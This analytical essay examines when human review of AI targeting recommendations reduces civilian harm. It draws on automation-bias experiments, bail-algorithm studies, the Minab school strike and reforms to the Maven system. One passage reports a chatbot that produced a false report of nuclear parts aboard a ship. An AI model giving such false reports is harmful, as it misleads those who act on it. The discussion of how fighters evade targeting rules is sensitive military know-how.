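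Suppose a share *w* of recommended strikes is wrong, and a reviewer cancels a share *q* of the wrong ones and a share *r* of the right ones. As before, *C* is the cost of killing a civilian and *M* the cost of sparing a fighter. Review reduces harm if:

*w* × *q* × *C* > (1 − *w*) × *r* × *M*

If 100 of 1,000 strike recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who cancels half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones stops 50 wrong strikes and 180 right ones. The review is worthwhile only if killing a civilian is more than 3.6 times as bad as sparing a fighter.

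If a reviewer cancels strikes at random, *q* and *r* are equal, so they drop out of the formula and leave *w* × *C* > (1 − *w*) × *M*. Random review therefore helps only when the army would do better still to call off every strike on the list.

### Cadets and aircraft

The best evidence on how future officers treat such advice comes from a May 2025 experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds per image. After most answers, they received advice from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

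The main analysis covers only AI advice on the easier images, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, with right and wrong advice combined | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

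The 3.9 percent figure understates how often cadets followed wrong advice, because about half of the 516 trials involved correct advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in twelve, which was still less than half the public's rate.

Kahn and colleagues describe the 44 and 45 percent as rejections of correct advice, or algorithm aversion. But they counted every unchanged answer, and the totals suggest that this includes answers that were already correct. About 258 of the cadets' trials must have involved correct advice. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the experiment, they would have already agreed with the advice in about 199 of those trials. In the other 59, they would have switched about 29 times and kept their answer about 30 times, rejecting roughly half of the correct advice they disagreed with.

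By the same rough method, the public rejected about four fifths of it. The two groups may therefore differ despite their nearly identical rates. The public also scored only 52 percent in practice, hardly better than guessing, so they had little basis for judging any advice.

By these estimates, the cadets would have ended up with the right answer in about 69 percent of trials with wrong advice and the wrong answer in about 12 percent of trials with right advice. Under the condition for useful review, if 10 percent of a system's recommendations were wrong, reviewers like them would reduce harm as long as killing a civilian was at least 1.6 times as bad as sparing a fighter. If 1 percent were wrong, killing a civilian would have to be at least about 17 times as bad.

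Real officers may do better or worse than the participants, who were cadets with only seconds to decide and no lives at stake. The advice was right only about half the time, no better than chance on a question with two possible answers, so a cadet who ignored it would have lost nothing on average. The results are therefore weak evidence of how cadets would treat software that is usually right. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, as reportedly happened before Minab.

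The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told it was still in training. Whether the adviser was software or a person made no measurable difference. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate, but it also means that an army could make its officers too trusting by overstating how well it has tested a system.

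The 702 members of the public came from a larger survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

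Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. If so, a short introductory course might make officers defer to software more, and only longer training would make them more careful. But how often participants switched their answers measures reliance rather than error, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. They also switched slightly more often on the harder images, where they were less able to check the advice.

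### What judges' overrides achieved

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where an algorithm advised judges to release or detain each defendant. Judges overrode about 12 percent of the recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain, which came to 18 percent of all recommendations.

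A judge may override an algorithm just because they prefer to release more people. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 80 percent the algorithm ranked safest would have missed court or been arrested again.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than random choice. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the study covered 62 judges, so the 10 percent who improved on the algorithm were about six people. These figures count judges rather than individual overrides because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have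 done if released.

The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm ignored. For instance, they gave more weight to aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. The weaker judges also showed occasion noise, becoming more likely to detain low-risk defendants after handling the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges did not override the algorithm more often, or for defendants who looked different on paper.

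A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. Court staff gave the judge a risk assessment only in even-numbered cases (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25 percent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make decisions measurably more accurate.

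But the algorithm alone would not have done better. It would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it, and it would have made more errors overall in predicting violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was preferable to the algorithm whenever needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to require bail from someone who went on to commit a violent crime. For missed court dates, needless bail had to be at least 1.63 times as bad.

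A difference in thresholds may partly explain why human judgment did well in Dane County and badly in the mid-Atlantic city. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the algorithm favoured cash bail in 36 percent and the judge imposed it in 25 percent, so some of the algorithm's extra false alarms came from its being stricter. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate.

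The judges in the two places also had different information. The judge in Dane County had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided before the hearing, using the same report that contained the algorithm's scores. That report included some facts the algorithm did not use, but most judges used them badly.

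People sometimes override a tool for reasons other than better prediction. Stevenson and Doleac report that judges in Virginia gave alternatives to prison or jail to fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom a risk tool recommended for them. Judges were also lenient with young defendants whom the tool rated as high-risk, because courts traditionally consider the young less blameworthy. In the published version of the study, they estimate that strictly following the tool would have put fewer people behind bars but lengthened sentences for the young. A soldier who spares a bathing enemy may likewise have judged the threat correctly, and an army that counts every override as a mistake will miss such reasons.

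Putting reviewers under pressure may not improve their judgment either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

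### Why review gets weaker

More accurate software leaves fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations in the first example falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the reviewer still cancels half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, review now stops 5 wrong strikes and 198 correct ones. Review would be justified only if killing a civilian were at least about 40 times as bad as sparing a fighter. Although the reviewer is as skilled as before, they would have to cancel far fewer correct recommendations to remain useful.

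Accurate software can also make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments on many kinds of tasks. According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations worked best when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, giving people the final decision tended to make results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes this effect in a test on spotting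 fake reviews, in which AI alone was 73 percent accurate.

This is an argument only against casual review. Most of these tasks treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. An army that considers killing a civilian ten times as bad as sparing a fighter can accept a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy if the reviewer stops enough wrong strikes.

A higher volume of recommendations weakens review because it leaves less time for each case. Suppose a team reviews 100 recommendations a day, 10 of them wrong, and catches 60 percent of the mistakes. Four wrong strikes get through. If the software then produces 1,000 recommendations a day, 100 of them wrong, and the hurried team catches only 20 percent of the mistakes, 80 wrong strikes get through. That is 20 times as many wrong strikes from 10 times as many recommendations. A 20-second review, like those one officer described in Gaza, leaves time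 to catch only an obvious mismatch.

A reviewer who has only the records the software used cannot catch errors in those records, even with more time. Suppose 60 of 100 wrong recommendations come from false or outdated records, and 40 come from the software giving the facts the wrong weight. A perfect reviewer could catch only the 40. The main American database did not show that the building in Minab was a school, so no reviewer could have learned this by checking it.

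### Independent evidence

The most direct remedy is to require evidence that the software did not use, such as a recent photograph of the building or a report from someone who knows the man. The Israeli army reportedly had such a rule, which required human intelligence to confirm Lavender's predictions. Rules like this work partly because they slow each approval, which limits the number of strikes to what the army can verify.

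The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written medical cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of errors, which partly cancelled out. This does not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' finding, because pooling several answers is a different procedure from letting one person overrule a machine.

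The result may not carry over to targeting. Doctors and AI models learn about diseases in different ways, but an analyst and a program trained on analysts' labels may both mistake the same farm tool for a rifle. The written cases also gave correct facts to both the doctors and the models.

### A second analyst who does not see the recommendation

A reviewer who knows what the software recommends may defer to it, as the captain of the Sides deferred to the Vincennes. An army could instead have a second analyst assess the case from the raw intelligence before seeing the recommendation. If the analyst's assessment differed from the recommendation, another person would examine the reasons before anyone approved a strike.

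There is good evidence that recommendations influence people beyond the information they contain. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

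Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if the decision turns out badly. An officer who approves a recommended strike could have similar protection, while one who cancels it may be blamed if the target later plants a bomb. Hiding the recommendation would remove this pressure from the officer's first assessment. But the pressure would return once officers learned what the software had advised, unless the army also protected those who cancel strikes for good reasons.

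The Dane County trial shows roughly how such a procedure would work, because in half of the cases the judge decided without seeing the algorithm's recommendation. In those cases, the algorithm recommended cash bail 36 percent of the time, and the judge and the algorithm both chose it 16 percent of the time. Requiring both to agree would have cut cash bail by more than half compared with following the algorithm alone. When the judge could see the recommendation, both chose cash bail in 18 percent of cases, though the two-point difference could be due to chance.

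A third person would have had to settle the 30 percent of cases in which the two analysts disagreed. For an army with 1,000 recommendations a day, that would mean 1,000 full assessments by second analysts and then 300 further reviews. This is probably too slow for incoming missiles, but not for a building that planners have had on a list for years.

### Permission to cancel but not to add

Another option is to let reviewers cancel strikes that the software recommends but not order strikes that it does not recommend. Few of the people the software rules out as targets are fighters, so any strikes that reviewers added would be likely to hit civilians.

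Suppose software assesses 1,000 people and recommends striking 100, of whom 10 are civilians. The 900 it clears include 20 fighters. A reviewer cancels half of the recommended strikes on civilians and a fifth of those on fighters. If the rules allow adding targets, the reviewer also adds a quarter of the fighters the software missed and 2 percent of the civilians it cleared.

| | Civilians struck | Fighters struck |
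|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 90 |
| Reviewer may only cancel | 5 | 72 |
| Reviewer may cancel and add | 23 | 77 |

Letting reviewers add strikes as well as cancel them hits 5 more fighters and kills about 18 more civilians. A bad reviewer who can only cancel strikes can still let fighters escape but cannot add civilians to the list. Compared with no review, cancel-only review saves 5 civilians but strikes 18 fewer fighters, which could do more harm overall if those fighters would go on to kill many people. Cancel-only review also fails if commanders set a quota of strikes, because staff will then replace each cancelled target with a more doubtful one.

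Virginia's courts tried a different one-way rule. A risk tool for sex offenders could raise the top of the recommended sentence range for high scorers but could not lower the range for anyone. Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences rose for high scorers but fell so much for the others that the average sentence dropped. They suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient.

A rule that only allows cancellations could backfire in a similar way. Analysts who know someone else can cancel a strike may forward doubtful names they would previously have removed. If the share of wrong recommendations in the example doubled from 10 to 20 percent, the reviewer would cancel 10 of the 20 and leave 10 civilians on the list, as many as there were at the original error rate with no review.

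No published trial appears to have tested any of these procedures in military targeting. An army could start one by mixing cases with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work, without carrying out strikes on those cases. It could vary what the reviewers see and what they may change, and record the two rates that determine whether review reduces harm: the share of wrong recommendations they cancel (*q*) and the share of right ones they cancel (*r*).

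## Whether consistent errors are found and corrected

The strongest reply to worries about bias in software is that people can correct the bias. Once engineers know that a program mistakes farm tools for rifles, they can run the same images again, find the cause and send a corrected version to every base on the same day. If a thousand officers make that mistake to different degrees, the army has to find and retrain them one by one, and some will start making it again.

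*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, makes this argument by comparing two studies he worked on. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with invented CVs, and employers called back applicants with typically white names about 50 percent more often than those with typically Black names. The other examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted medical costs, and because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers helped the manufacturer build a version that also predicted illness, which cut the bias by 84 percent, whereas no similar revision could correct the employers' bias.

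The hospital researchers had both the program's scores and later medical records that showed who was really ill. To correct targeting software in the same way, an army has to learn the true outcome of its strikes, keep a record of the software's inputs, trace the cause of an error, change the system and retest it, all of which are harder in war.

### Learning who died

After a US-led coalition drove Islamic State out of the Syrian city of Raqqa in 2017, Amnesty International and Airwars counted more than 1,600 civilians killed by the coalition's attacks. When they published that figure in 2019, the coalition had acknowledged 159 deaths, about a tenth as many. For the whole air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, Airwars estimates more than 8,000 civilian deaths, while the coalition acknowledges about 1,400.

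The military probably undercounted civilian casualties by a large margin because of how it checked reports. In the 1,311 Pentagon assessments that Azmat Khan obtained for the New York Times, the Pentagon found 216 reports of civilian casualties credible, or about one in six. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They relied heavily on aerial video, so when civilians weren't visible in the footage, the attackers could miss them and investigators could then reject the report. Monitors can overcount, though, because several forces were attacking at once and local reports may list one person twice or describe a fighter as a civilian.

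Commanders are also reluctant to find such mistakes. Wes Bryant told ProPublica that the first response of every command is "No, we didn't kill civilians." RAND's analysis of Raqqa, which ProPublica quotes, found that military leaders "too often waved off reports of civilian casualties" and too rarely learned from strikes that went wrong. One exception, by Bryant's account, was Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered detailed reviews of mistaken strikes when he headed the Joint Special Operations Command and used the results to change procedures.

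Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab, according to Bloomberg interviews with officials, cited in Torpey (2026), *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. A source quoted by The New Arab said that officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened. But few targeting errors would be easier to notice, since the missile killed more than 100 children in a well-documented building.

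Most errors leave less evidence. In September 2025 the US military said it had attacked a weapons dealer for the militant group al-Shabaab in north-eastern Somalia. Villagers told reporters that the missile had killed Omar Abdullahi, an elder known for settling disputes between clans. The military released no details, citing operational security, so outsiders cannot establish which account is right, or what went wrong if the villagers are correct.

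### What a delay costs

The harm that one flaw does depends on how long it lasts:

expected harm from one flaw = wrong strikes per day × days until the flaw is found and fixed

Suppose an army strikes 400 targets a day, a little more than the American average in Iran, and a flaw in its software makes 1 percent of those strikes wrong, or four a day. Each wrong strike gives the army a chance to notice the flaw. If it recognises a share *d* of wrong strikes as mistakes, it will have made 1/*d* of them, on average, by the time it recognises the first.

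| | Fast detection | Slow detection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong strikes recognised (*d*) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Wrong strikes before the army recognises one | 2 | 10 |
| Days this takes | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Further days to trace and fix the flaw | 2 | 30 |
| Total wrong strikes | 10 | 130 |

In the slow case, 120 of the 130 wrong strikes happen after the army knows that something is wrong, so a pause would prevent those 120. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, objects that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that the law of war does require attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But that duty covers only the attack in question, and an army may not yet know which other targets on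 its list have the same fault.

The pause could cover only some targets. Suppose all the wrong strikes in the example are on buildings whose records nobody has checked for five years, and such buildings make up a tenth of the targets, or 40 strikes a day. Suspending those strikes for 30 days would prevent 120 wrong strikes and delay 1,080 valid ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay does. Delay matters less for a naval base, which will still be there a month later, than for a missile launcher, which may have moved or fired by then.

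Even a quick correction comes too late when an army attacks many targets at the start of a campaign. At an error rate of 1 percent, the first 1,000 targets in Iran would have included ten wrong ones, all struck within 24 hours.

Still, being correctable can make up for a much higher error rate. Suppose officers make scattered mistakes in 1 percent of strikes and never improve, while software makes mistakes in 3 percent until someone fixes it and none afterwards. At an equal pace of strikes over a 90-day campaign, the software makes fewer mistakes if the fix comes within the first 30 days. In general:

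latest day for the fix = length of campaign × officers' error rate / software's error rate

This calculation favours the software because it leaves out the chance that a fix works only partly or that the next update introduces another flaw. It also leaves out the chance that officers improve, as they apparently did in Afghanistan after 2009.

### Tracing the cause

The next step is to record the inputs, which software should make fairly easy. But investigators need the database as it stood on the day, the exact version of the program and whatever the officer saw on the screen. If a language model was used, they also need its original answer, because repeating the question may produce a different one.

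The public account of Minab has similar gaps. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that analysts can compare satellite images from different years to look for changes, but that it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed* reports that it is also unclear whether Central Command used "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. The remedy depends on these facts. If analysts compared the images and missed the change, they need better training or tools, but if nobody asked for the comparison, the army needs a rule requiring someone to ask.

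Responsibility for the error is also spread among several organisations. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the main database, Palantir makes the software, and Central Command develops and approves the targets. A US official said the findings were examined further after April because of the long history of the failures and the number of possible missteps, according to the television station KEYT.

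Tracing a shared error should also lead investigators to its other victims. The blogger dolos, in *Oops we did it again*, suspects that a strike at Lamerd, another Iranian town, also resulted from an old target outline that covered a whole compound even though one corner had become a school. This is a guess from public information, but an army with good records could test it by listing every target whose outline or supporting evidence was equally old.

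### Changing the system

The reply holds only if one change corrects every case. One change is enough for a threshold, and it was enough for the crack cocaine sentencing ratio, which Congress changed in 2010. But the thousands of mistakes in an outdated database need separate corrections even though they share a cause, so removing a school from the list still leaves a clinic in the next town on it.

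The American database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. According to The Decoder, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The military's automated replacement, MARS, is years late, although the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Analysts reviewed the building in Minab several times, but nobody updated its entry, so the army's main difficulty there was getting a correction into the system.

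Suppose such a database has 50,000 entries, and an analyst can properly check 20 a day. A team of 50 would need 50 working days to go through it once. Staff with the right skills may also be scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. People have to correct such a database one entry at a time, much as they have to retrain officers one at a time.

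### What changed after Minab

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by September 2026 Central Command had tightened how it reviews and refreshes planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had also made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more information from public sources.

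A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new functions look for facts that would disqualify a target and for mistakes that human reviewers may have missed. The functions have reportedly caught some of these mistakes already. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an error it catches can return whenever someone uses the same entry elsewhere.

Whether such a check would have found the school depends on what information it uses. Neither a program nor a human reviewer can identify the building as a school from the outdated entry alone. A program can flag the entry as old, but the targeting platform already gave such warnings before the war, and commanders bypassed them.

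The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, so a program that compared target lists with public maps could have flagged it. Adding public information is therefore probably the most valuable of the reforms. It will help less in places with poor maps, or where a family has moved into an abandoned guardhouse. It would also lead to a new error if analysts took the absence of a school on the map as proof that a building is military.

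Using AI to recheck intelligence can introduce new errors. Torpey also describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran after a chatbot used by a special operations analyst produced a false report of nuclear weapon parts aboard. A language model that reviews targets could likewise produce a false reason to approve an invalid target or reject a valid one.

The number of anomalies that the new functions have caught does not show how well they work, because it leaves out those they missed. A proper retest would use old target lists whose mistakes investigators have since established. Suppose a list has 1,000 sites, 50 of which have become civilian. A check that flags 80 percent of the civilian sites and 5 percent of the military ones would produce about 88 warnings, 40 of them correct, and miss ten civilian sites. An army needs all of these figures, since staff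 may start to ignore the warnings if they find that more than half are false. The Pentagon has published no such test of the changes to Maven.

### When opponents learn the rule

A consistent error is also easier for an enemy to identify. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to sneak up on a robot that engineers had trained to detect people through its camera. All eight reached it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The engineers had trained the robot on people walking. A human guard would at least have heard the Marines giggling under the box.

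Fighters gain more from learning a targeting rule when it is applied consistently, as the threshold model shows. In that example, fighters scored 3, the army's rule was to strike anyone above 2, and unbiased officers hit 84 percent of the fighters. If the fighters change their habits just enough to score 1.9, a machine with no noise hits none of them, while the officers still hit 46 percent. To reduce their risk from the officers to about 2 percent, the fighters would have to score 0, like ordinary civilians.

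An opponent can also shift danger onto other people. Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald (2014) reported in The Intercept that some Taliban leaders, knowing that American forces tracked phones, handed out SIM cards at random among their units. Other people lent their phones to friends or relatives without knowing the phones were being tracked. In both cases, a strike could kill whoever was carrying the phone. In the threshold model, an enemy who makes civilians look more suspicious has the same effect as a bias against the lookalikes, so a small change could lead the machine to strike all of them.

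Human forces are predictable too. During the Kosovo war of 1999, Yugoslav troops set out dummy tanks, and NATO pilots bombed some of them. In 2010, American troops in the Afghan town of Marjah complained that insurgents would shoot at them, put down their weapons and walk away, knowing the Americans' rules of engagement forbade firing at unarmed people. Armies publish much of their doctrine and take years to rewrite it, whereas engineers may be able to retrain a program overnight.

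An opponent also has to discover the software's rule before exploiting it. The Marines could safely try tricks on the robot, but a fighter who guesses wrong about a strike threshold may die. Officers therefore have an advantage mainly in novel situations, where they may notice something absurd that the software wasn't designed to detect. When the trick is familiar, as with dummy tanks, software that combines several kinds of sensor may do better than a pilot.

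Checks that protect civilians can be abused in the same way. If an army always removed buildings labeled as schools on a public map from its target list, an enemy could label its barracks a school. The army would then have a reason to distrust such labels, which would endanger real schools. It is safer for the army to treat the label as a reason to look for independent evidence than as proof that the building is a school.

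Armies keep the details of their targeting secret partly so that enemies can't exploit them, but secrecy also makes errors harder to find. In Raqqa, outsiders found most of the civilian deaths that the coalition had not accepted. After each strike, an army can publish the time and place without revealing the software's thresholds, so that residents can report who died. Independent investigators with security clearance could then match those reports to the software's records and look for other targets affected by the same error.
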